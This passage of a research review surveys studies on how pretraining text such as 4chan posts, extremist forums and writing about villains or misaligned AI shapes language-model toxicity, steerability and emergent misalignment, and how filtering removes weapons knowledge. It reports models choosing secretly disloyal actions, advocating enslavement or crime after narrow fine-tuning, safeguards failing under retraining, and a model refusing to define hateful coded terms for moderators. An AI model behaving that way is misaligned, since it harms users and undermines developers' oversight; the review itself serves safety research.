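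Li and colleagues present this as confirmation of the toy result, but they didn't measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. A probe can become more accurate because the model represents toxicity more strongly, even if the direction for toxicity overlaps with other concepts as much as before. The hypothesis explains why 4chan text might make a model easier to correct, but the experiment could succeed for another reason.

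### What happened after steering and post-training

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly through activation steering, which involves no further training. They chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the activations of those heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. They tested three strengths of shift.

The prompts were 3,000 items from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

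| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

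Without steering, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering reversed the order, cutting the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by two thirds and the clean model's by only an eighth, with almost no increase in loss. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic, but they were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

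With a written instruction to be respectful, the 4chan model had a similar but smaller advantage, scoring 29.1 on ToxiGen while the clean model scored 32.1.

Steering is mostly a research technique, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more to developers. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

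| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After fine-tuning, 4chan text made hardly any difference. The gap between the 0% and 10% models was under two points on ToxiGen and just over two on RealToxicityPrompts. After DPO, the gaps were 11 and 17 points. The two models' losses after DPO were nearly equal (2.71 and 2.73), so the 10% model's improvement didn't come from worse language modeling. This makes the DPO result the best evidence in the study. Oddly, DPO barely improved the 0% model. A failed training run could explain that, but the 5% model falls between the other two, which suggests a real trend.

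Finally, Li and colleagues attacked the models with a program that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a difference between them.

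### How far the result can be trusted

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by 46%, compared with 24% for the clean model. A model that writes broken sentences will also write fewer insults, so the very low scores in the last row of the steering table deserve little weight. The lower attack success rate under strong steering may have the same cause.

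Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Under weak steering, the 4chan model does better on both tests than a clean model with the same loss probably would, though by only about four points on RealToxicityPrompts.

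The results on the two tests may differ because the researchers fitted their probes on ToxiGen. Steering based on those probes could work especially well on prompts like ToxiGen's, so RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent check. This explanation doesn't apply to DPO, which used no probes and produced the larger gap on RealToxicityPrompts.

The models with 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, and the researchers compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU. Two billion extra tokens seem unlikely to have halved a toxicity score by themselves, but the kind of text may matter apart from its toxicity. Forum posts are short, informal and argumentative, and C4 has less writing of that kind. Training a third set of models on C4 plus posts from a friendly forum would show whether the abuse itself lowered the score.

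Li and colleagues scored every output with Perspective API and define toxicity as what it detects. It missed about half of the toxic pages in the test by Mendu and colleagues, so a low score doesn't guarantee harmless text. The steering may also have worked mainly on vocabulary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe in another model back to its inputs and found that its decisions largely depended on a few features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words. If the probes in OLMo-1B worked the same way, steering would suppress slurs but not a formal argument for murder, such as the one in the 1998 tract, and nobody tested whether these models would judge such an argument to be right.

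Steering could also affect how a model writes about the groups that 4chan attacks. Li and colleagues fitted separate probes and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in two models. The list included "Jew" and "Jews" for the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and "Gay" for the clean model. If the steering directions are also close to these words, pushing a model away from toxicity might make it less likely to mention Jews or gay people, even in a neutral sentence. That would be bad for fairness, and Perspective API would not detect it.

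### Larger models and a partial rebuttal

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on larger models. The closest evidence is in *Llama 2*, which reports that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. Llama 2 models have up to 70 billion parameters, many more than OLMo-1B, but this observation doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

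Toxicity steering works on larger models. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) tested a new steering method on several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. On those two, it reduced toxicity by up to 43% more than an existing method, with no loss of general language ability. A trained classifier and a language model both graded the outputs, so the result doesn't depend on one scorer. Nobody had added 4chan text to these models' training data to improve steering. Larger models may therefore learn a good enough concept of toxicity from the web text that developers already use, in which case adding more 4chan posts would help little.

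In the closest thing to a rebuttal, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing a subject from pretraining data can make a model easier to control on that subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

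A model trained on data with only individual medical words and phrases removed learned to refuse medical questions selectively. It refused them twice as often as a model trained on the unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the one on toxicity. A model that has never been trained to predict medical terms can learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. This rule fails for toxic text because nearly all of the words also appear in harmless sentences in the training data. Their follow-up supports this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

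By this reasoning, much extremist text belongs in the same category as toxic text. A tract that quotes the Sword Verse shares most of its vocabulary with commentary on the verse, so a model trained without such tracts could not identify them by unfamiliar words.

The result for toxic wording should not be generalized to every kind of unwanted text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for discussion of misaligned AI systems, which can leave the final model less aligned when it appears in pretraining data. Developers can also label harmful passages in the training data, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues did in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), rather than remove them or include them unchanged.

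### Teaching detectors the language of extremist forums

Some extremist writing has its own vocabulary. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the coded language of Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. They define extremism as ideology that promotes violence against an out-group. One Incels user wrote about people "going ER", which means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3 explained the phrase as extreme emotional distress. It also took "roping", which means suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships. A moderator who relied on these explanations would miss the references to murder and suicide.

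The researchers collected 19.4 million posts from the two forums. They first asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 coded terms from each forum, and experts graded the answers. When the prompt gave only the term and a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of the definitions for Incels were correct. When the prompt also named the forum, explained the task and quoted ten posts containing the term, 90.3% were correct. Accuracy for Stormfront with ten posts was lower, at 73.5%, perhaps because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols that can't be understood from context.

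So a general model can learn much of this language from its prompt, without new training. But someone must first notice the term and find ten posts that use it. Example posts were less helpful for deciding whether a word was coded language at all. They made most models label more words as coded, which caught more of the real terms but produced more false alarms. In a few cases the model refused to define a term on the grounds that it was hateful. This happened mainly when the prompt didn't mention the research purpose, and it shows that safety training can hinder moderators.

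De Kock and colleagues also used the posts to further train XLM-T, a model that classifies text and isn't designed to write it, on about nine million posts from each forum. They then taught it to grade posts from a separate dataset, mostly jihadist and alt-right, on how urgently they needed intervention and how radical they were. They also tested it on hate speech. The table gives F1 scores for English text, in percent, averaged over the categories in each task.

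| Extra training | Need for intervention | Level of radicalisation | Hatred of immigrants | Hatred of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Both forums | 66.7 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Most of the scores for extremist content improved by two to four points. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came when the model trained on the Incels forum also learned to predict the ideology behind each post. Gains for hate speech were only about one point, but they matched the content of the forums. Training on Stormfront improved scores for hatred of immigrants, and training on Incels improved scores for hatred of women. GPT-2's gains after training on scripture had no such pattern.

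The gains on extremist content are harder to explain. Training on posts by misogynists improved the grading of jihadist and alt-right text, and de Kock and colleagues suggest that radical communities share features of language. Training on informal English could also explain the gains, and the researchers didn't test this by training a copy of the model on an ordinary forum. In French, the extra training gave little or no benefit, and with posts from both forums the score for level of radicalisation fell from 61.7 to 58.8. A model that had learned something general about radical argument might have improved more in French.

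### One model to write and another to moderate

De Kock and colleagues suggest using one model to generate content and another to monitor radical content and hate speech, because filtering that keeps a model from writing toxic text may also make it worse at detecting such text.

The proposal puts knowledge and disposition in different programs. A classifier trained on millions of Stormfront posts can be biased or wrong, but it can't write a recruitment speech for a user. The XLM-T result also shows that a developer can add extremist text after pretraining, so moderators can still use that text even if it is removed from a writing model's corpus. Access is also easier to control. Anyone could download GPT-4chan, whereas De Kock and colleagues give their data and models only to verified researchers who agree to terms of use. They acknowledge that their tools could still contribute to unjust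 profiling or to the prosecution of people who have not yet done anything.

However, they didn't compare a pair of specialised models with a single model that does both jobs. They also can't show that filtering caused the failures they found, because they had no filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model to compare. Coded terms may instead be rare, or too new to appear in the training data.

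A chatbot also needs some of the monitor's knowledge. If a user says he is thinking of "going ER", a model that never learned the phrase may respond as if he were only upset, when he is talking about murder. The developer could have the monitor read every conversation and warn the chatbot, but the chatbot would still have to reply sensibly to a threat it didn't understand. The monitor would also need regular retraining, because forum users keep inventing words.

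The proposal also conflicts with Li and colleagues' findings. If their DPO result holds for large models, filtering toxic text out of the writing model's training data would make that model harder to correct. A developer who accepted both would train the monitor on extremist forums but leave some toxic text in the writing model's training data. The right amount is unclear because the 10% that worked best for OLMo-1B came from tests on small models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

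## Experiments on whether text about wrongdoers shapes a model's character

A model that monitors a forum only has to recognise arguments for violence, but a chatbot could also offer them as its own. Whether it does depends on its dispositions, and since 2025 several teams have studied how training text produces these. They trained models on text about AI systems, wrong advice and web pages about villains. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on scripture or a corpus of extremist writing, so the effects of manifestos or violent scripture have to be inferred from these results.

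### Text about AI systems that behave well or badly

Novels, films and safety papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a test of whether a model that has learned from such text behaves like those systems when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what they learned about AI:

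- One learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional minds such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the data.
- A third learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful or deceptive action.
- The last learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

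The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals.

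About two thirds of the questions came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents depicted the situations in those questions. The rest came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
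| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the fairer test, because each article question had about 2,800 documents that nearly gave away the answer. Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect on both sets of questions. Text about misaligned AI had no effect on the textbook questions and a small effect on the article questions, where the share of worse actions the model chose rose from 45% to 51%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise may mean only that the model lost a weak preference for the better action.

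The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the blocklist removed neutral writing about AI as well as hostile portrayals. The loss of the hostile portrayals may therefore not be the only cause of the improvement.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model with added text about well-behaved AI did so on 9%. The model with added text about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct if a model has learned about it early, as in the 4chan experiment.

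The timing of the added text also seems to matter. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers added the misaligned text only in midtraining, the last stage before post-training. After post-training, that model was still worse than the ordinary one, at 60% compared with 46% without a system prompt. Good examples also worked when added late. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when they were added only in the final 1% of base-model training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout pretraining.

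With the good examples, average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the researchers added the examples late. The largest drops were 11 points each, on tests of school science and physical common sense. Removing discussion of AI lowered accuracy by about one point. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance could account for some of these differences.

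One of the researchers later wrote in an online discussion of the results that the team didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because adding positive text had worked much better. A model that knew little about misalignment would also be a poor adviser to safety researchers and policymakers. The researcher was more interested in keeping the information and using special tokens to give the model a separate identity.

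If the same holds for extremist text, developers might do better to add good responses to a tract than to delete it. Many of the positive documents showed an AI system considering a harmful action, giving the reasons for it, and deciding against it. A commentary that explains why the Sword Verse doesn't license killing has a similar form. But nobody has tested whether training a model on many such commentaries would make it less likely to justify violence.

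### From bad code to praise of harm

The positive documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

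Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

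The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their grading instructions mentioned endorsing murder and enslavement, so this test comes closer than most in the field to measuring whether a model justifies harm. But it also counts many other kinds of answers, including bad advice to a user in danger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and that the rate depends on the choice of judge and scoring thresholds. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on flawed code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice.

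### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened these one at a time.

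Ten features had a strong effect, and the researchers named the strongest "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Most of the other features related to sarcasm or fiction.

According to the researchers, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Malicious speakers are more likely to give wrong advice, so training on wrong advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other habits. In the mixture formula, the weight of one group of sources would rise in almost every context. One of the researchers' checks supports this explanation. When they strengthened only the toxic persona feature in the original model, the model became better at predicting the wrong advice.

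The pretraining-style documents that most activated the feature mainly contain speech by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives several examples. In a wartime transcript, a captured German pilot laughs about firing on a crowd in a market square. In one piece of fan fiction, a woman schemes to force a man into marriage, and in another, a man boasts of a system for seducing women. Other examples include a news report on an award for sexist remarks.

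None of these examples is scripture or an extremist tract, and at least two are journalism that quotes offensive speech without approving of it. A filter designed to remove extremist text would probably not remove any of them.

The documents also can't show where the feature came from. OpenAI writes in its summary that the model learned it from text describing bad behaviour, which is plausible. But Wang and colleagues searched an open collection of web text that differed from the pretraining data they had used to build the autoencoder. Their search shows which text activates the feature, but other documents may have produced it.

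With the feature strengthened, GPT-4o sounded like a cartoon villain. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on power over others that used ritual sacrifice to keep followers afraid. This bears little resemblance to the legal argument of the 1998 tract.

A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features were also less active in the misaligned models, and that restoring activity in some of them improved the models' behaviour. A model can therefore become more willing to endorse harm partly because its usual character has weakened.

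### Training on the web pages themselves

If models learn a misaligned character from villains on the web, training on pages about villains might bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Models trained on wrong advice about medicine, law and security gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The researchers identified features in the models that caused such answers, then ranked a million web pages by how strongly the pages activated each feature.

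The top pages included descriptions of dark fictional characters, accounts of coercive control, and reports of vigilantes that framed harm as self-defence. Many were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. The vigilante reports were the closest thing to extremist text in any of these experiments, because they justified harm.

The researchers then trained three models on selected pages. Some versions of the data kept the human writing, lightly cleaned and paired with a suitable question. For others, a language model wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration.

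The human-written versions led to misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. The synthetic versions led to misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with only 5% incoherent. On Gemma 3, the largest of the models, the synthetic versions reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for synthetic answers inspired by random web pages. The subject of the pages therefore contributed to misalignment, but it didn't have much effect when the models were given the original human-written text.

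The human-written result is less conclusive than it looks, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers alone, the 4.6% misalignment rate rises to about 7%, and the 10.4% rate rises to about 12%. However, human-written pages chosen at random gave much the same results as the pages about villains, which suggests that the villains did not cause the few misaligned answers.

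Wang and colleagues had also found only small and inconsistent effects from human-written data, and those models showed little activity in the toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the synthetic versions worked because of their question-and-answer form or because of how language models write. They suggest that such training may only attach an existing character to the assistant rather than add a new one.

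### When the villain appears in pretraining

A villainous character seems to form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) examined copies saved at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each point, they had the model continue stories about a man who means to cause harm and stories about a man who doesn't. They took the difference between its average activations on the two sets as a direction for "evil".

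The direction was usable after 0.22% of pretraining, and its effect on the copy of the model it came from levelled off by about 12 billion tokens of training. Directions from early copies still made the finished assistant write more malicious answers. DPO, the preference training also used in the 4chan experiment, reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

If extremist and hateful documents made up 1 in 2,000 of those first 12 billion tokens, as in the estimate for Dolma, they would account for about 6 million tokens. Fiction, news and ordinary arguments between strangers contain far more text about malice. Removing extremist documents would therefore probably not prevent a model from learning what evil is, but it might prevent it from learning something more specific, such as a religious argument for killing civilians.

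### A historical villain from scattered facts

A model can also take on a particular person's outlook without seeing that person's arguments. In a second paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on harmless biographical facts that fitted Adolf Hitler but didn't name him led it to answer as Hitler and to become more broadly misaligned. Checking each fact separately would have given no reason to remove any of them.

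In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that answers as a person also treats that person's beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five period types. In some tests they put up to 32 first-person facts about the figure in the prompt without giving a name. In others they trained the model on answers in character. They then used probes, fitted to tell true statements from false ones, to see how the model represented the figure's beliefs that are now known to be false. On the scale they used, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

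Training on in-character answers raised these false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3, although the model identified itself as the figure 98% of the time. Emergent misalignment raised false beliefs about historical evil much more, by 0.28. The largest shifts were for statements that denied atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them.

The misaligned model also stood by false claims 56% of the time when a user challenged them, compared with 14% for the model trained in character. This comparison is rough because the two models were challenged on different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than anything like belief.

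Their results give some reason to distinguish between a model reciting views and endorsing them. A model that speaks as a crusader at a user's request may change very little internally. Longer character training, in which the model also wrote, as the figure, about its own outlook, had deeper effects. After this training, Llama 3.3 defended the figure's beliefs 62% of the time.

### From villains to manifestos and scripture

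The case for concern about extremist text combines these findings. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters. Later training or a prompt can lead it to act as one of them, and that character's attitudes then appear in its answers on other subjects. Manifestos and some scriptural narratives contain characters who present killing as right, so a model that learned from them might become more likely to present it that way too. The evidence for each of these steps comes from other kinds of text.

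People who write manifestos don't present themselves as villains. The passages that activate the toxic persona feature mostly show people whom a reader would recognise as bad, whereas bin Laden writes as a dutiful believer. In 1 Samuel 15, the narrator presents the slaughter of the Amalekites as right, and Saul loses God's favour for sparing their king and the best of the livestock. A model that keeps its assistant character away from villains might not keep it away from characters who seem righteous. The features that Vetter and colleagues found offer some support for this worry, since they included moral rules about gender, rhetoric that mobilises a group, and propagandistic praise as well as villains. Strengthening any of these features could produce misaligned answers. However, the researchers took the features' labels largely from automatic summaries and didn't check how much of the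 underlying text was extremist.

It is also unclear how much point of view matters. A tract argues in the first person, while a chronicle or a news report describes what others did. Description can clearly have an effect, since the synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* included news and plot summaries about AI systems and still changed the models' choices. First-person statements of belief can have less effect than one might expect. The model trained to speak as a Catholic rarely refused anything until its training also included refusals.

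The documents about AI were more relevant to the test questions than a manifesto would be, because the questions addressed the model as an AI. A story about an AI system that refuses to deceive its developers bears directly on how such a model should act. Nothing in a prompt to an ordinary assistant identifies it with Saul or with a militant in 1998. However, the toxic persona feature responds to human characters, and it changed GPT-4o's answers when the model spoke as an assistant. Human examples can therefore influence an AI character, but so far researchers have shown this only after deliberately training a model on bad answers or directly changing its activations.

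Most of the evidence for that influence comes from fine-tuning, which adds a few thousand similar examples at the end of training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that even these examples create a general evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a model gave more evil answers the closer a test prompt was to its training data. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and how evil the answers were was −0.73. They found no single direction for misalignment that carried over between misaligned models, and they consider the effect fundamentally different from a change of persona. If they are right, extremist text would mostly affect answers to questions that resemble it, as the mixture formula also predicts.

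Researchers have less evidence on whether ordinary documents can instil values as well as questions and answers can. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the two using text that favours concern for animals. But one model was trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens of documents and the other on only 0.19 million relevant tokens of questions and answers, so a difference between them could come from the amount of text as well as its form.

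The amount of text also weakens the inference. Extremist and hateful documents make up an estimated 1 in 2,000, and the synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* were about 20 times as common. Even at that level, the bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Training on about 120 examples of correct code then almost eliminated these answers. In a web corpus, pages that only discuss hatred or violence far outnumber pages that promote them, so a model is also trained on many opposing examples.

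Those comparisons use percentages, but the absolute number of texts may also matter. Five per cent of the OpenAI dataset was only 300 examples, whereas Dolma may hold 2.5 million extremist or hateful documents. *Alignment Pretraining* lists as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to shape a model's behaviour as the corpus grows. If so, the rarity of extremist or hateful text protects a model much less than the percentages suggest.

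Religious text is common enough that its share of the pretraining data is less of an obstacle, but very little of it recounts a massacre. Religious writers also disagree with one another about violence, while all the synthetic documents in a given experiment conveyed the same message.

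## Experiments that remove harmful text, and what removal costs in capability

Most of the experiments described so far added text to a model's training data, but developers who worry about harmful text usually remove it before pretraining. Researchers have measured the effect of removing toxic text and dangerous scientific knowledge by training one model on a filtered corpus and another on the original. Apparently no one has done this for extremist tracts or violent scripture.

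### Filtering for toxicity and for quality

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports an early large comparison, for which Shayne Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. To test toxicity filtering, they scored every document in C4 and the Pile from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They tried five thresholds and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

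To measure toxic writing, they then had each model continue the same set of openings, 25 times each, and recorded how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. To measure recognition of hate speech, they trained each model further on hate-speech datasets and tested how well it separated hateful items from harmless ones. They also tested question answering on about 30 datasets. The table gives results for C4, and its last two columns show the change relative to the unfiltered model.

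| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic after harmless openings | Toxic after toxic openings | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
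| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output after harmless prompts, but it removed 39% of the data. It also did the most damage to the ability to recognize toxic text. On the hardest dataset, which people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The 0.7 threshold seems like a better compromise because it reduced toxic output considerably with only a small loss of recognition.

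A change of one or two per cent in recognition could be noise. The paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, and they differ by 1.9 points on one of the hate-speech datasets, though their averages nearly agree. But recognition fell steadily as the filter tightened, on both C4 and the Pile, so the effect is probably real. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements.

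Under the strictest filter, question-answering scores fell by 4.4% on questions drawn from the web and 3.8% on those from Wikipedia, but by only 0.3% on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of this loss may come from having less data. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would have shown whether it did, but they didn't do this.

The researchers also tested a quality filter, which kept documents that resembled Wikipedia and books. Removing the worst 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, and by more than 6% on biomedical and academic questions. It also increased the model's toxic writing by 7%. Books help explain this increase, since they scored high on both quality and toxicity. They contain well-edited sentences along with swearing, sex and violence. When the researchers removed books from the Pile, toxic writing fell by about 6% and question-answering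 scores by 2.7%.

The benefit of quality filtering may not carry over to larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models given enough training benefit from low-quality text, at least when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. The study covers low-quality text such as junk pages, not toxic text, but it suggests that removing documents could reduce a modern model's capability more than the 2023 results imply.

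Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and use later methods to restrain what it writes. None of their tests measured whether a model would justify harm. In the only test that covered religion, models continued openings about gender, race and religious groups, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2% under the strictest filter. The paper doesn't give separate results for religion.

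### Removing knowledge of weapons

Later studies had a narrower target. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the toxicity experiments.

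Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues report the change as a share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The unfiltered model had little of the measured knowledge, and filtering reduced it by a third. Performance did not drop significantly on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some filter thresholds and worsening at others.

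Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The best one, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. But when the team used the two in sequence to filter the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A classifier for extremist text could fail in the same way, and its builders wouldn't find out until they had trained a model on the filtered data.

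### Ignorance that survives retraining

Anyone can further train a model whose weights are published, so its developer also needs to know how easily the model can relearn what the filter removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used harmless research topics as a stand-in for it.

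The filter used a list of technical terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. The strictest version removed all other documents, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining and restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the standard multiple-choice test measured knowledge poorly, since always picking the longest answer would get 46% of its biology questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They found no overall loss on tests outside biology.

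They then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The models regained some of the knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts how a model processes harmful material internally. It quickly stopped working even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

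O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large obstacle in itself, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run more. They think the cost of good training data matters more. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed as a safeguard in a simpler situation, when the prompt contained the relevant text. The filtered models were given 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract in the prompt. They answered well because they could still use information in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied text at the same time.

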